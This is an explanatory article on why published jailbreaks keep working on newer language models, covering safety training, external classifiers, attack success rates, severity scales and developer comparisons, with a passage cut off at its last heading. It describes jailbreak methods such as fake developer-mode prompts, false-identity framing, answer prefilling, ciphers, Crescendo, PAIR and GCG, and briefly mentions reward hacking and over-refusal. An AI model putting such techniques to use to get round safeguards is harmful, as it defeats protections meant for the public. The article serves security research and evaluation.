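# Does weak safety training explain why jailbreaks still work on recent AI models?

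## Safety training, jailbreaks and how success is counted

A jailbreak is an input that gets an AI model to give help its developer trained it to refuse. Large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, normally refuse requests for working malware or instructions for making a nerve agent. Users and researchers have been finding ways around those refusals since around the time the assistants were released, and some techniques published in 2023 still work on much newer models. A common explanation is that developers did too little safety training, the part of training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. Whether that is right depends partly on what people mean by "the same attack" and "it works", because they use both phrases to mean different things.

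### How a model learns to refuse

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model goes through a very large body of text, much of it from the web, and repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or a piece of a word). After each prediction, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the actual next token slightly more probable. Most of what the model can do comes from this stage, including grammar, programming, dozens of languages, and a good deal of chemistry and computer security that a criminal could use. A pretrained model does not yet have a settled habit of answering questions. It may follow a question with three more, because lists of questions occur in its data.

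In instruction tuning, the developer collects requests paired with good answers, written by people or another model, and trains the model to predict those answers just as it earlier predicted web text. After enough pairs, the model habitually treats whatever a user types as a task.

Safety training usually starts with example answers too. The developer adds harmful requests paired with refusals, and harmless requests that look alarming paired with ordinary help. Without the harmless examples, the model would soon refuse to discuss rat poison or the history of terrorism, because these harmless requests resemble harmful ones. Researchers call this over-refusal.

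The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and a scoring system gives each one a reward. The scoring system is often a second network that the developer trained on human or AI judgments of which of two answers is better. The algorithm makes high-reward answers more likely, commonly with a penalty for moving too far from the model's earlier behavior. The model earns rewards for refusing harmful requests and for giving useful answers to harmless ones.

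Safety training gives the model a learned tendency to refuse, not a rule that it looks up. This tendency is stored in the same parameters as the model's knowledge of French or Python. The developer tests the model to find out how far the tendency extends.

### Safeguards outside the model

A company that offers a model as a service can also surround it with external safeguards, such as classifiers that screen requests and answers, monitoring, and controls on who may have an account. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported nonprofit whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, distinguishes these "system-level" mitigations from "model-level" ones, which are built into the model, in its *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025). *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks and defenses, divides defenses more finely, by the point at which they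 act. A defense can screen the prompt before the model sees it, add safety instructions to the system prompt (the standing text that an operator places ahead of the conversation), retrain the model, intervene while the model is producing its answer, or filter the finished answer. Retraining is among the most common defenses in the survey. It works without external components when the model is in use, but it must be repeated for every new model, with good data and a lot of computing power.

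In a July 2026 post about its model Claude Fable 5, Anthropic says it trains classifiers, separate AI systems that accompany the model, to detect and block dangerous cybersecurity requests. It lists "model safety training" as a different layer, alongside access controls and offline monitoring. Anthropic sets the classifiers to block some requests that are probably innocent. It made this "safety margin" wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models, which causes more false alarms.

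Filters can greatly reduce the measured success of jailbreaks. Anthropic reported that its Constitutional Classifiers, which examine both prompts and answers, cut the success rate of 10,000 jailbreak prompts from 86 percent to 4.4 percent, as Kumari recounts in *Explained* (Business Standard, November 2026). The classifiers caused this drop without changing how well the model itself had learned to refuse. A low success rate against a commercial service may therefore owe little to safety training, and an outside tester who sees only a blocked request often cannot tell which layer blocked it.

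Open-weight models, by contrast, can be run with no filter at all, because their developers publish the parameters for anyone to download. The only protection left then comes from training. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* quotes Zico Kolter, co-founder of the AI safety startup Gray Swan, as saying that a company hosting such a model itself wants to know that "by default, it has reasonable alignment built in". Someone who has the parameters can also retrain the model until it stops refusing, and then doesn't need a clever prompt. Xu and colleagues exclude that kind of tampering from their study of jailbreaks because they want to examine failures in the model's own behavior.

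### Attack texts and attack methods

Xu and colleagues define a jailbreak formally, and the definition is worth having because each part of it can vary between studies. Let *M* be a model with safety training and *P* a harmful request that *M* would normally refuse. The attacker applies some transformation *T* and sends *T(P)*. The model returns a response *R* = *M(T(P))*. A judge, which may be a person or a program, then compares the response with the original request, and the jailbreak has succeeded if

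Judge(*R*, *P*) = true.

The judge uses *P*, never *T(P)*, because the disguised wording may no longer show what the attacker wanted.

An attacker may transform a request by wrapping it in a role-play, putting it in code or an unusual spelling, translating it, or filling the conversation with invented examples of an assistant that complies. Crescendo, a technique Microsoft described in 2024, starts with innocuous questions and gradually moves toward the forbidden subject. According to Kumari, Microsoft said the technique could get past safety filters in fewer than 10 exchanges.

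Whether an attack responds to the model matters more for the argument about old attacks. A static attack is a fixed text or transformation that the attacker reuses however the model reacts. CipherChat, from 2023, is static because it encodes each request with a set scheme, and Xu and colleagues class it among the attacks that need no feedback from the target. An adaptive attack changes in response to refusals. PAIR and TAP, also from 2023, use a second language model to write a prompt and revise it based on the target's replies. According to the survey, each can produce more than 100 variants for a single harmful goal, while CipherChat yields fewer than 10.

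An attack text and an attack method need separate names. The best-known role-play prompt, DAN ("Do Anything Now"), circulated as text that users could copy. A developer can collect such texts and train the next model to refuse them. PAIR is a procedure for generating prompts. Running it against a model released in 2026 produces prompts that did not exist in 2023 and that nobody could have put into the training data word for word. Both DAN and PAIR count as legacy attacks, meaning attacks that were public before the model under test was released, even though the prompts PAIR produces are new.

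Some attacks can be static or adaptive, depending on how the tester uses them. GCG (2023) searches for a string of characters that makes refusal less likely, and the search needs access to the internals of an open model. A tester can run the search again on a new open-weight model, which is an adaptive attack, or paste a string from an earlier search into a closed model, which is a static attack. Papers may report both as results for GCG.

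*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) used four families of automated attack and 7,826 harmful requests, with a toolkit that directs an attacker model against a target model and scores the replies. In a test like that, the age of the attack family is a poor guide to the age of the prompts.

### Attack success rate

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that a judge counts as having drawn harmful help from the model:

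attack success rate = successful attempts ÷ all attempts.

The formula is simple, but a tester has to settle several things before applying it. Suppose a tester takes 10 harmful requests and runs the same attack on each of them 10 times, which makes 100 attempts. One judge is lenient and counts any reply that is not a refusal. The other is strict and counts only replies that contain usable harmful help. These invented results could all come from the same 100 replies:

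| What the tester counts | Lenient judge | Strict judge |
|---|---|---|
| First attempt at each request | 3 of 10 (30%) | 1 of 10 (10%) |
| All attempts | 30 of 100 (30%) | 12 of 100 (12%) |
| Requests that gave way at least once in 10 attempts | 8 of 10 (80%) | 5 of 10 (50%) |

One tester could truthfully report 10 percent and another 80 percent, and readers can't safely convert one figure into another. If every attempt had an independent 12 percent chance of success, the share of requests that succeeded within 10 tries would be 1 − 0.88¹⁰, or about 72 percent. In the example it is 50 percent under the strict judge, because some requests succeed repeatedly and others never do. Real requests vary in the same way, so extrapolating from a single-try average tends to overstate how many requests will succeed with repeated tries.

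Benchmarks make these choices differently. Scale AI, a data company, counted replies to the same 1,000 human-written prompts at two thresholds of harm in its *Adversarial Robustness* leaderboard, which it retired in January 2025. It ranked models on "high harm" alone and gave a second figure that also included lesser harm. The simplest judges look for stock phrases of refusal, and they misclassify replies when a model declines in unfamiliar words or complies with gibberish. Scale AI rejected such keyword checks as brittle for its later benchmark, *Fortress*, and wrote a separate scoring guide for each prompt, which a panel of language models applies. It also paired every adversarial prompt with a benign one and published an over-refusal score next to the risk score. A model that refuses everything would have an attack success rate of zero, so a low rate means little without the over-refusal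 score. Some evaluators also grade how useful the answer would be to an attacker.

A headline success rate should state the number of tries, as Gray Swan's does. Its tracker gives rates "within 15 attacks", iAfrica reported in December 2026, although those figures are for prompt injection (instructions that an attacker hides in material the model processes), not jailbreaks. According to the same tracker, safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure. Even an unchanged prompt can fail once and succeed later, because models do not always give the same output.

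The measured success rate also depends on which requests are tested. The nonprofit FAR.AI built *ClearHarm*, a set of unambiguously harmful questions, after finding that some developers' own rules permit a model to answer many of the questions in older benchmarks. An answer to one of those older questions counts as a successful attack even though the model may have been following its rules. Attacks were less successful on ClearHarm than on the older sets. Success is also overcounted when a model would have answered the same request without the jailbreak. MLCommons, an industry benchmarking consortium, addresses this by measuring a "resilience gap", the drop in a system's performance between ordinary use and use under attack. All 39 models it tested scored worse under attack.

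The success rate also doesn't show why an attack worked. Xu and colleagues point out that two attacks with similar success rates may exploit quite different weaknesses and call for different defenses. Even a carefully measured rate is therefore limited evidence about safety training.

### Effort and severity

A second measure is how much work an attacker needs to find a universal jailbreak, one technique that works across most harmful requests in a domain such as biology or cybersecurity. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reports the time its testers take, and FAR.AI reports the cost. FAR.AI combined more than 60 publicly documented techniques into 1,500 attacks on each of four models, and it counted an attack as universal if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, according to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold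 Gap* (2026). Measuring time or cost separates models that can be jailbroken quickly from those that take long work, which a success rate after unlimited tries would not do. The result still depends on who is searching and how. Where FAR.AI's search found nothing, the money spent (about $14,200) is a lower bound for that search method, and a more skilled team might have succeeded for less.

Neither measure shows how much harm a jailbreak could do, which became a practical problem in 2026. Within days of Fable 5's release in June, US officials received reports that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken it and extracted information useful for cyberattacks. The Commerce Department then barred foreign nationals from using the model, and Anthropic withdrew it from the public, as the think tank CNAS recounts in *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026). No agreed scale existed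 for rating the jailbreak's severity. Outside researchers had already faced this problem in smaller cases. Developers listen to reports but dispute their severity, FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, wrote in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*.

Anthropic published a draft severity scale in July. In November the Frontier Model Forum followed with version 1.0 of a Jailbreak Rating Framework, which is very similar and which applies only to cybersecurity. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, the Forum scores four things from zero to three:

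| Component | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Nothing beyond what existing models or tools offer | About what the model could do with no safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one specific action or target | Works across at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack without redesign |
| Ease of deployment | Needs an expert to steer it | A novice can run it with little effort |
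| Ease of discovery | Needs heavy spending, special access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

Severity is based on capability gain and scope, and likelihood on the two kinds of ease. Severity and likelihood are then combined into a rating from low to critical. Capability gain matters most because it sets limits on the rating regardless of the other scores. The Forum is taking comments until December 21, 2026, and advises against relying on the system before then.

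Capability gain is measured against what other tools can already do, so the same result can rate lower as those tools improve. Anthropic illustrates this for its own draft with Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbroken model that found the flaw then would have received a severe rating, but one that finds it today rates zero because every scanner already detects it. An attack text from 2023 is likely to get full marks for ease of discovery under the Forum's scheme, but it may still rate at the bottom if it only extracts what an attacker could get elsewhere.

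## The argument from old attacks, premise by premise

In *Security Stress Test*, published by FAR.AI in May 2026, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine report that an old jailbreak worked on a new model in 100 percent of cases. They tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The model refused every direct request for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. They then used, word for word, a jailbreak that someone had written for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and shared on social media. The text pretends to put the model into a developer's test mode with no restrictions.

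Two other attacks did almost as well, each succeeding 99.6 percent of the time. One gave the user a false identity with special authorization. The other supplied the opening of the model's own answer, so that the model seemed to have already judged the request safe. The testers put the attacker's effort at about 15 minutes for the public jailbreak, 45 for the false identity and 150 for the prefilled answer. They don't report how many requests they used or who judged the replies, although a rate of 99.6 percent would require at least about 220 attempts if it is simply successes divided by attempts. They say the jailbroken model kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding, so the successful replies were probably not gibberish.

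Struppek and colleagues conclude that updates to the model's internal safeguards, "if any", failed to address a publicly known weakness. They tested the model from outside, so they could not tell whether DeepSeek had trained against the attack and failed or had never tried. They do not claim that DeepSeek did too little safety training, though their conclusion comes close to it.

Cisco came closer to taking it in early 2025, in a post about DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model that writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Working with the University of Pennsylvania, Cisco ran an automated jailbreaking algorithm on 50 requests drawn at random from HarmBench, a public benchmark of 400 harmful behaviors. The algorithm found a jailbreak for all 50, and the assessment cost less than $50. Cisco suggested that DeepSeek's cost-saving methods "may have compromised its safety mechanisms". The methods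 it named were reinforcement learning, having the model check its own reasoning, and distillation, in which one model learns from the output of another.

The test gives that suggestion little support. The attacks succeeded on all 50 requests with R1 and on 48, or 96 percent, with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, according to TechRadar's *DeepSeek ‘incredibly vulnerable’ to attacks, research claims*. SecurityWeek's *DeepSeek Compared to ChatGPT, Gemini in AI Jailbreak Test* gives a rate of 26 percent for OpenAI's o1 and between 36 and 96 percent for the other models besides R1. Llama was not one of the reasoning models in the test, but o1, which resisted best, was. Cisco also had no pair of models that differed only in how cheaply their developers had trained them. Larger comparisons, including the US government's evaluation of DeepSeek models published by NIST, have the same problem.

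Cisco's own later work makes the cheap-training explanation harder to defend. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) tested leading closed models, which are expensive, and they report in the subtitle that these models "collapse under iterative pressure". They also warn that success rates from single-turn prompts may not be enough to base safety decisions on.

### The argument in full

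Spelled out, the argument from an old attack has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The attack was public before the developer finished training the new model.
2. The attack works on the new model.
3. Training the model against the attack was feasible, and the protection would have held.
4. Therefore the developer did too little safety training.

FAR.AI's result fits this form fairly well. Cisco's hardly fits, because its algorithm searched for a jailbreak for each request instead of reusing an old text. Cisco says the algorithm surpassed its earlier TAP method, so even the procedure was partly new. In *Researchers say they had a ‘100% attack success rate’ on jailbreak attempts*, Dyos (2025) wrote in Fortune that the researchers had used 50 common "jailbreak" prompts, but the 50 prompts were harmful requests, and the jailbreaks came from the search. Someone who read only the Fortune article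 would think R1 had failed against 50 well-known tricks.

### What the developer could have known

The argument works only if the attack was public before training ended, whereas a legacy attack is usually defined as one that came before the model's release. Suppose a developer settles its safety training data in January, finishes training in March and releases the model in May. An attack posted in April is a legacy attack, but the developer could not have trained against it without starting training again. If the attack appeared in February, the premise is true, though the developer would have had to reopen its data to use it.

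The premise is probably true for V4-Pro, because the jailbreak circulated when V3.2 was the model people wanted to break. But Struppek and colleagues don't give a date for either the post or the end of V4-Pro's training, and the argument depends on which came first.

Attacks also differ in how public they are. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) followed prompts on the website Jailbreak Chat through 2023 and used the site's votes to find the day each one peaked, or went "viral". In its simulation of users, novices tend to pick popular prompts and experienced users follow the newest ones. A developer that watches only for popular prompts will learn of an attack later than an experienced user does. Developers also have a lot to watch, as one Reddit forum on jailbreaking ChatGPT had about 141,000 members in 2025 (Fire, Elbazis and colleagues, *Dark LLMs*, 2025).

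Fire and colleagues found that many leading models, including commercial ones, were still vulnerable to a method that had been on Reddit for more than seven months. They reported this to several providers. Some never replied, and others said such weaknesses fell outside their bug bounty programs, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. A provider that receives such a report can no longer claim not to know about the problem. The finding is weaker evidence about training, because Fire and colleagues do not show that the providers finished training these models after the method appeared. If a model was already in service when the method appeared, its failure seven months later shows that the company did not update it or its filters.

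In other cases the developer had the public text but could not have known that it would work on the next model. A developer preparing training data can try old texts only on the models it already has. If a text hides the request in a cipher that the current model can't read, the text fails, and the developer has no reason to train against it. The next model may be able to read the cipher and may comply. The premise about timing is true here, since the text was public the whole time, but nobody knew during data preparation that it would work. The same can happen with a text that was written for another company's model and fails on all the models the developer has.

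Such a developer can still run its collection of old attacks on the finished model before releasing it. Skipping that check is a testing mistake, and the model may ship with a vulnerability that a few minutes' work would have revealed. Calling this "too little safety training" suggests the wrong remedy, because more training on the data available at the time would not have included the attack.

DeepSeek cannot easily claim that it didn't know about the jailbreak, which targeted its own previous model and took FAR.AI about 15 minutes to use. DeepSeek also had experience with this kind of testing. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the company's account of how it built R1, describes a collection of 2,232 jailbreak templates that the company combined with harmful test questions to see how its models held up. If DeepSeek kept that collection up to date, adding a text that was circulating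 against V3.2 would have been routine. Either DeepSeek did not test V4-Pro with that text, or it did and released the model anyway.

### What "it works" establishes

FAR.AI used the existing wording, so there is little doubt that the same attack worked. The evidence from *Dark LLMs* is less clear. Fire and colleagues found "many" models vulnerable to the method from Reddit, then developed it into a more comprehensive attack that worked on nearly all of them. Only the first result is evidence about an old attack, because a model trained thoroughly against the original method could still be vulnerable to the new version.

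A successful jailbreak also doesn't show which layer of defense failed. FAR.AI sent its requests through DeepSeek's official API. For R1, DeepSeek's official service used a separate risk control system, in which a list of keywords flagged suspicious conversations and a second model reviewed them. When Guo and colleagues combined their templates with the test questions, R1 gave unsafe answers 85.9 percent of the time without this system and 4.3 percent of the time with it. If a similar system was screening requests to V4-Pro, it stopped none of those that used the public jailbreak. If there was no such system, the jailbreak succeeded partly because of a decision about external safeguards.

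### Whether training would have held

The premise about training is true only if the developer could have taught the model to refuse this attack without unacceptable tradeoffs, and the model would have kept refusing it after later training and small changes to the attack.

There is good evidence that developers can stop particular jailbreak texts. SecurityWeek's *ChatGPT, DeepSeek Vulnerable to AI Jailbreaks* reports that in early 2025 the security firm Kela found two well-known persona jailbreaks that worked on R1 but no longer worked on ChatGPT. One asks the chatbot to act as an evil confidant and the other as a character without restrictions. Kela then used evil-persona jailbreaks to break Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-VL. OpenAI had evidently found some way to stop the two texts, but outsiders can't tell how much of the fix was safety training and how much was filtering. FAR.AI's *Scaling Our Impact,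 Accelerating Critical Research* reports that developers corrected a related kind of weakness. After FAR.AI told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic about test results on models' attempts at persuasion, newer models made far fewer attempts, and in some cases the rate fell by more than 50 percentage points. That result does not concern jailbreaks, and the timing alone does not prove that the disclosure caused the change.

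*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) reports the most direct test of whether a defense can learn from a public attack. The researchers gave several defenses one successful example of each of six attack strategies, including PAIR, Crescendo and ciphers. A language model then made 1,000 attempts per strategy to imitate these examples. The best defense, a classifier that screens requests, learned from the imitations and from harmless queries. Afterwards, the success rate of new attacks using the same strategies fell by a factor of more than 240. For variants the classifier had not seen, such as Morse code where the examples had used a Caesar cipher or ASCII codes, the rate fell by a factor of more than 15. Refusals of harmless queries rose only a little.

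So one public example can be enough to train a defense that blocks many related attacks. But that defense was a classifier, which has only one job. A chatbot that learns to refuse the same attacks must still write code and answer questions about poisons in detective novels, and further training may change what it has learned about refusing. The drop from 240-fold to 15-fold also shows how much protection can be lost when an attacker changes the method. Peng and colleagues turned to rapid response because stronger standing defenses kept failing, and they mention that outsiders had publicly broken even a leading one within hours of its release.

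The premise is therefore plausible for an unchanged text like the one FAR.AI used. DeepSeek could very probably have stopped those exact words. An attacker could still have used the false-identity attack, which took 45 minutes and worked 99.6 percent of the time. By FAR.AI's estimates, blocking only the public jailbreak would have delayed an attacker by half an hour. The attacker would also have needed access to the system prompt, which anyone running an open-weight model has. The fix would have been worth making, because an unskilled person copying a text from social media might have given up when it failed, but it would not have made V4-Pro hard to jailbreak.

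For an attack method such as PAIR, the premise is much less certain, because training on prompts the method has already produced may not carry over to new ones.

### Four meanings of "insufficient"

Even if all three premises are true, they show only that the developer left out something it could have included. "Insufficient safety training" could refer to at least four different omissions, each needing a different remedy.

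"Weak safety training" most plainly means too little training, so that more of the same would have solved the problem. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) takes this view of R1, calling its harmful answers "unsurprising" because the model had not had extensive safety training. DeepSeek reports that R1 did have some. The company labeled responses to 106,000 prompts as safe or unsafe, trained a scoring model on them, and used its scores as rewards during reinforcement learning. No one has proposed how many examples safety training needs to count as enough, so there is no standard for judging whether R1's was "extensive."

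DeepSeek also had a reason to limit this training. In the last stage of reinforcement learning, it used general requests and their rewards only for the final 400 of 1,700 steps. Guo and colleagues explain that longer training on such rewards can lead to reward hacking, where a model learns to score higher without getting better at what the developer wanted. They saw this with the helpfulness scores, which rose while R1's programming results got worse. More steps of the same training might therefore have damaged the model without making it safer.

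"Insufficient" can also mean that the developer did plenty of training but on the wrong range of inputs. FAR.AI's results look like an example of this. A model that refuses every direct request has learned to refuse, but it doesn't apply that behavior when someone wraps the request in a false test mode. *Towards Understanding the Safety Boundaries of DeepSeek Models* (2025) found the same pattern in earlier DeepSeek models, which resisted direct requests but were brittle under jailbreaks. It suggests that DeepSeek may have optimized their safety training for explicit threats. Similarly, *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* (2025) describes "selective strengths but limited alignment generalization" in DeepSeek's models when the attacks varied. This problem is a case of distribution shift, and another hundred thousand examples of direct requests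 would do little to fix it.

A developer may instead have used the wrong kind of training, in which case neither more examples nor a wider range would help much. A comparison of two DeepSeek models points this way. R1 and DeepSeek-V3 grew out of the same pretrained model, and DeepSeek says it used a similar mix of preference data and prompts for both. Without the risk control system, the jailbreak templates raised V3's share of unsafe answers from 17.6 to 36.4 percent and R1's from 25.2 to 85.9 percent. If the safety data really were similar, their quantity cannot explain such a gap, and the training that turned the shared base into a reasoning model is an obvious possible cause. This is better evidence for Cisco's suspicion about DeepSeek's methods than Cisco's own test, although it doesn't show how much those methods cost. It is also not a controlled experiment, because the two models differ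 in many other ways.

Finally, the developer may have accepted the weakness to make the model more useful. DeepSeek has stated a preference for few refusals. One of its safety evaluations gave 5 points to an answer that addressed a risky question with suitable cautions, 4 to a refusal and 0 to an unsafe answer. That preference is mild, and unsafe answers earn nothing, so the scoring alone would not lead a company to tolerate jailbreaks. Customers may put more pressure on developers to reduce refusals. Fireworks AI's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 available now on Fireworks*, a sales page for a later version of the model that FAR.AI tested, advertises "Zero Refusals" to companies doing security work, which lose time when a model declines to examine malicious code. A reseller's advertising does not prove what DeepSeek intended, but it shows that some buyers regard refusals as a defect.

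A developer may also decide to put most of the protection outside the model. Guo and colleagues advise anyone who builds a service on DeepSeek's open models to add risk controls like the company's own. With DeepSeek's controls running, R1 rejected 87.3 percent of the jailbreak attempts, compared with 1.9 percent without them. This arrangement may be sensible for DeepSeek's own service, though not for downloaded copies. A critic who thinks the company struck the wrong balance is disagreeing about priorities, and the company might accept every fact in the critic's argument.

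### When the claim becomes empty

The four meanings are easy to confuse because a successful jailbreak seems to confirm all of them. Some people go further and treat any successful jailbreak as proof that safety training was insufficient, which defines "sufficient" training as training after which no attack works. "Jailbreaks work because safety training is insufficient" then means only "jailbreaks work because the model can be jailbroken". That is true, but it doesn't explain why the attacks work or help a developer decide what to change.

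Using "weak" this way also makes the claim impossible to disprove. Suppose a developer doubles its safety data and an old attack still works. Someone who uses the word this way will reply that the developer should have tripled the data. If the developer then shows that the data included the exact text of the attack, they will reply that it didn't appear often enough.

The claim can be tested only if safety training is measured independently of whether the attack worked. The measure could be the number of examples, the range of attack kinds they cover, or the share of training steps spent on them. If the amount of training matters, a model with more safety training should resist attacks better than an otherwise similar model with less. If the problem is narrow coverage, adding examples of one kind of attack should help against that kind and do less against others. Evidence that a developer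 trained heavily on an attack that still works would count against both explanations.

Outsiders rarely have such measures. Guo and colleagues disclosed more than many companies do, but they do not say how many of the 106,000 prompts, if any, were jailbreaks. Without that figure, nobody can tell from the published account whether R1 failed because it was trained on too few jailbreaks or because the training on them didn't work.

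### How much one success should change a belief

An old attack that works is still evidence, and Bayes' rule can show how strong that evidence is. The rule weighs each explanation by how probable it was beforehand and how well it predicted what happened. The numbers below are invented.

Start with even odds, a probability of 0.5, that the developer trained the model against a particular attack. Suppose that an unchanged old text works with probability 0.9 if there was no such training and with probability 0.1 if there was. The text works. The probability that the developer did not train against it is now

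(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.45 ÷ 0.50 = 90 percent.

Now suppose that the tester uses an adaptive attack. It too works with probability 0.9 on a model without the training. But it can often find a way around the training, so it works with probability 0.6 on a model that had it. After a success, the result is

(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.45 ÷ 0.75 = 60 percent.

The same arithmetic shows what to believe if the attack fails:

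| Attack | Chance of success without the training | Chance of success with the training | Probability of "no such training" after a success | Probability of "no such training" after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged old text | 0.9 | 0.1 | 90% | 10% |
| Adaptive attack | 0.9 | 0.6 | 60% | 20% |

The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio between the two chances of success, which is 9 to 1 for the old text and only 1.5 to 1 for the adaptive attack. Cisco's perfect score against R1 came from an adaptive search, so it is strong evidence that the search could break R1 but, on numbers like these, weak evidence about what DeepSeek had trained R1 to resist. FAR.AI's public jailbreak is closer to the old text in the example.

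The 90 percent depends on the other assumptions too. Suppose there was already good reason to think that the developer had trained against the attack, with a probability of 0.8. A success with the old text then raises the probability of no such training from 20 percent to about 69 percent, while a success with the adaptive attack raises it only to about 27 percent. The figure of 0.1 also assumes that training against a text nearly always holds. If later training often undoes it, so that the text still works half the time on a model that had the training, a success raises the probability of no such training from 50 percent to only about 64 percent.

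If the same jailbreak text works on 250 requests in a row, the tester can be confident that it works, but has not made 250 separate observations of the developer's training. Whatever made the first request succeed probably made the others succeed too, so multiplying the 9-to-1 ratio by itself 250 times would be a mistake.

Selective reporting can weaken the evidence further. A tester might try 20 old jailbreaks and report only that "an old jailbreak still works". Even if the developer had trained against all 20, and each had an independent 0.1 chance of working anyway, the chance that at least one would work is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 percent. Without any such training, it is practically certain that at least one would work. If we start from even odds, the report therefore raises the probability of "no such training" only to about 53 percent. If the tester had added that the other 19 failed,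 the report would have been strong evidence that the developer had trained against old attacks and missed one. Struppek and colleagues describe three attacks on V4-Pro, all of which worked, so there is less reason to suspect selective reporting in their result.

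## What comparisons between developers show

Testing the same attacks on several models gives better evidence about why jailbreaks work than one successful attack on one model, because the possible causes predict different patterns. In the comparisons that governments and academics have published since 2025, models of similar age and ability differ enormously in how well they resist jailbreaks, and much of the difference seems to depend on how hard each developer worked on its defenses. These results don't fit well with the idea that every language model is vulnerable for the same deep reason, since old attacks should then work about equally well on all of them. They also don't fit well with the idea that models become harder to jailbreak simply by being newer or more capable, since resistance should then rise with release dates or benchmark scores. It is harder to tell whether safety training,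 rather than developers' other work on defenses, made the difference.

### From ten minutes to seven hours

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) measures how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak, and so far they have found one for every system they tested. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, compares two leading systems that came out six months apart. An expert needed about 10 minutes to get the earlier system to answer requests about biological misuse and more than seven hours for the later one, roughly 40 times as long. The finished attacks worked about equally well.

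For the 10-minute attack, the expert only had to find and apply a publicly known weakness. The later system required a new jailbreak, so the testers could no longer rely on publicly known ones.

That doesn't prove that models in general became 40 times harder to jailbreak in six months. UK AISI doesn't name the two systems, and they may come from different companies. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's work at UK AISI, Xander Davies says the team took between about 30 minutes and about five hours to jailbreak the latest models, depending on the provider. If models of the same age can differ tenfold, a large part of the 40-fold gap could be due to differences between companies. The testers were also improving. Davies says attackers have answered every advance in defense with more sophisticated methods, so the later system might have taken even longer to jailbreak with the testers'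 earlier techniques.

Davies's comparison of two kinds of request avoids most of these problems because it concerns only one model, so age, capability and developer can't explain the difference. His team needed about five hours to jailbreak the model for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. Davies attributes the gap to the developer's dedicated work on a narrow set of requests. He says this is why a model can look robust in its developer's published tests while people on Twitter are already posting its harmful answers.

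Part of the gap may come from the subject of the requests. UK AISI notes that some kinds of misuse resemble few legitimate requests, which makes them easier to block without annoying legitimate users. A developer can refuse almost all requests about enhancing pathogens and lose few customers, but it can't do the same with computer security. Even in a well-defended category, the testers found harmful requests that a model answered without a jailbreak.

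### How little capability explains

When Davies entered the field, some people expected that smarter models would understand a situation well enough to stop giving harmful answers. To test this, UK AISI used attacks from a public competition on AI agent security that it ran with Gray Swan. It plotted each model's resistance to them against its score on GPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science. The R² was 0.097.

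R² measures how much of the variation in one quantity a line based on another can account for:

R² = 1 − (squared errors around the line ÷ squared errors around the average).

R² would be 1 if the line predicted every model's resistance perfectly, and 0 if it did no better than guessing the average. The actual value of 0.097 means that GPQA scores account for slightly less than 10 percent of the variation in resistance. Predicting a model's resistance from its score would give errors only about 5 percent smaller than guessing the average each time. The trend is positive, as Davies points out, but the correlation (the square root of R²) is only about 0.31.

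UK AISI does not state how many models the figure is based on. With 20 models, for example, a measured correlation of 0.31 would be compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.15 to 0.66, so capability might explain none of the variation or more than 40 percent of it. Davies also calls GPQA a flawed measure of capability. The result is evidence against the idea that smarter models automatically become safe, but it is too uncertain to show how much capability contributes.

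Davies concludes that "effort and investment" drove the improvement. He is well placed to judge, because his team has worked with most of the leading developers, including OpenAI on GPT-5 and Anthropic on its classifiers. But nobody has plotted resistance against effort, and UK AISI doesn't publish the hours or money each company spent. Ruling out another explanation doesn't show how much of the improvement came from effort.

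Developers' effort also includes more than safety training. Davies counts both extra training and separate classifiers as part of the investment. UK AISI credits OpenAI's deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about safety rules before it answers, but also credits Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and faster fixes for the jailbreaks that testers find.

### DeepSeek and the American models

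The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tests AI models for the US government. In September 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. R1-0528, which CAISI considered the most secure of the DeepSeek models, responded to 94 percent of overtly malicious requests that used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8 percent for the American reference models.

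A widely known technique thus worked nearly every time on one company's best model but rarely on its competitors' models. The models' ages don't explain this difference well, since R1-0528 and Opus 4 both came out in May 2025. A difference in capability is harder to rule out from this evidence alone, because CAISI also found that the DeepSeek models scored lower on almost every benchmark.

DeepSeek later closed that gap. CAISI (2026) judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about as capable as GPT-5, yet the copied jailbreak that Struppek and colleagues tried on V4 Pro worked every time. The comparison is loose because the testers and attacks were different, and CAISI evaluated V4 Pro only for capability and cost. Still, the result suggests that reaching GPT-5's level of capability is not enough to stop a well-known attack.

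### Thirteen attacks on ten models

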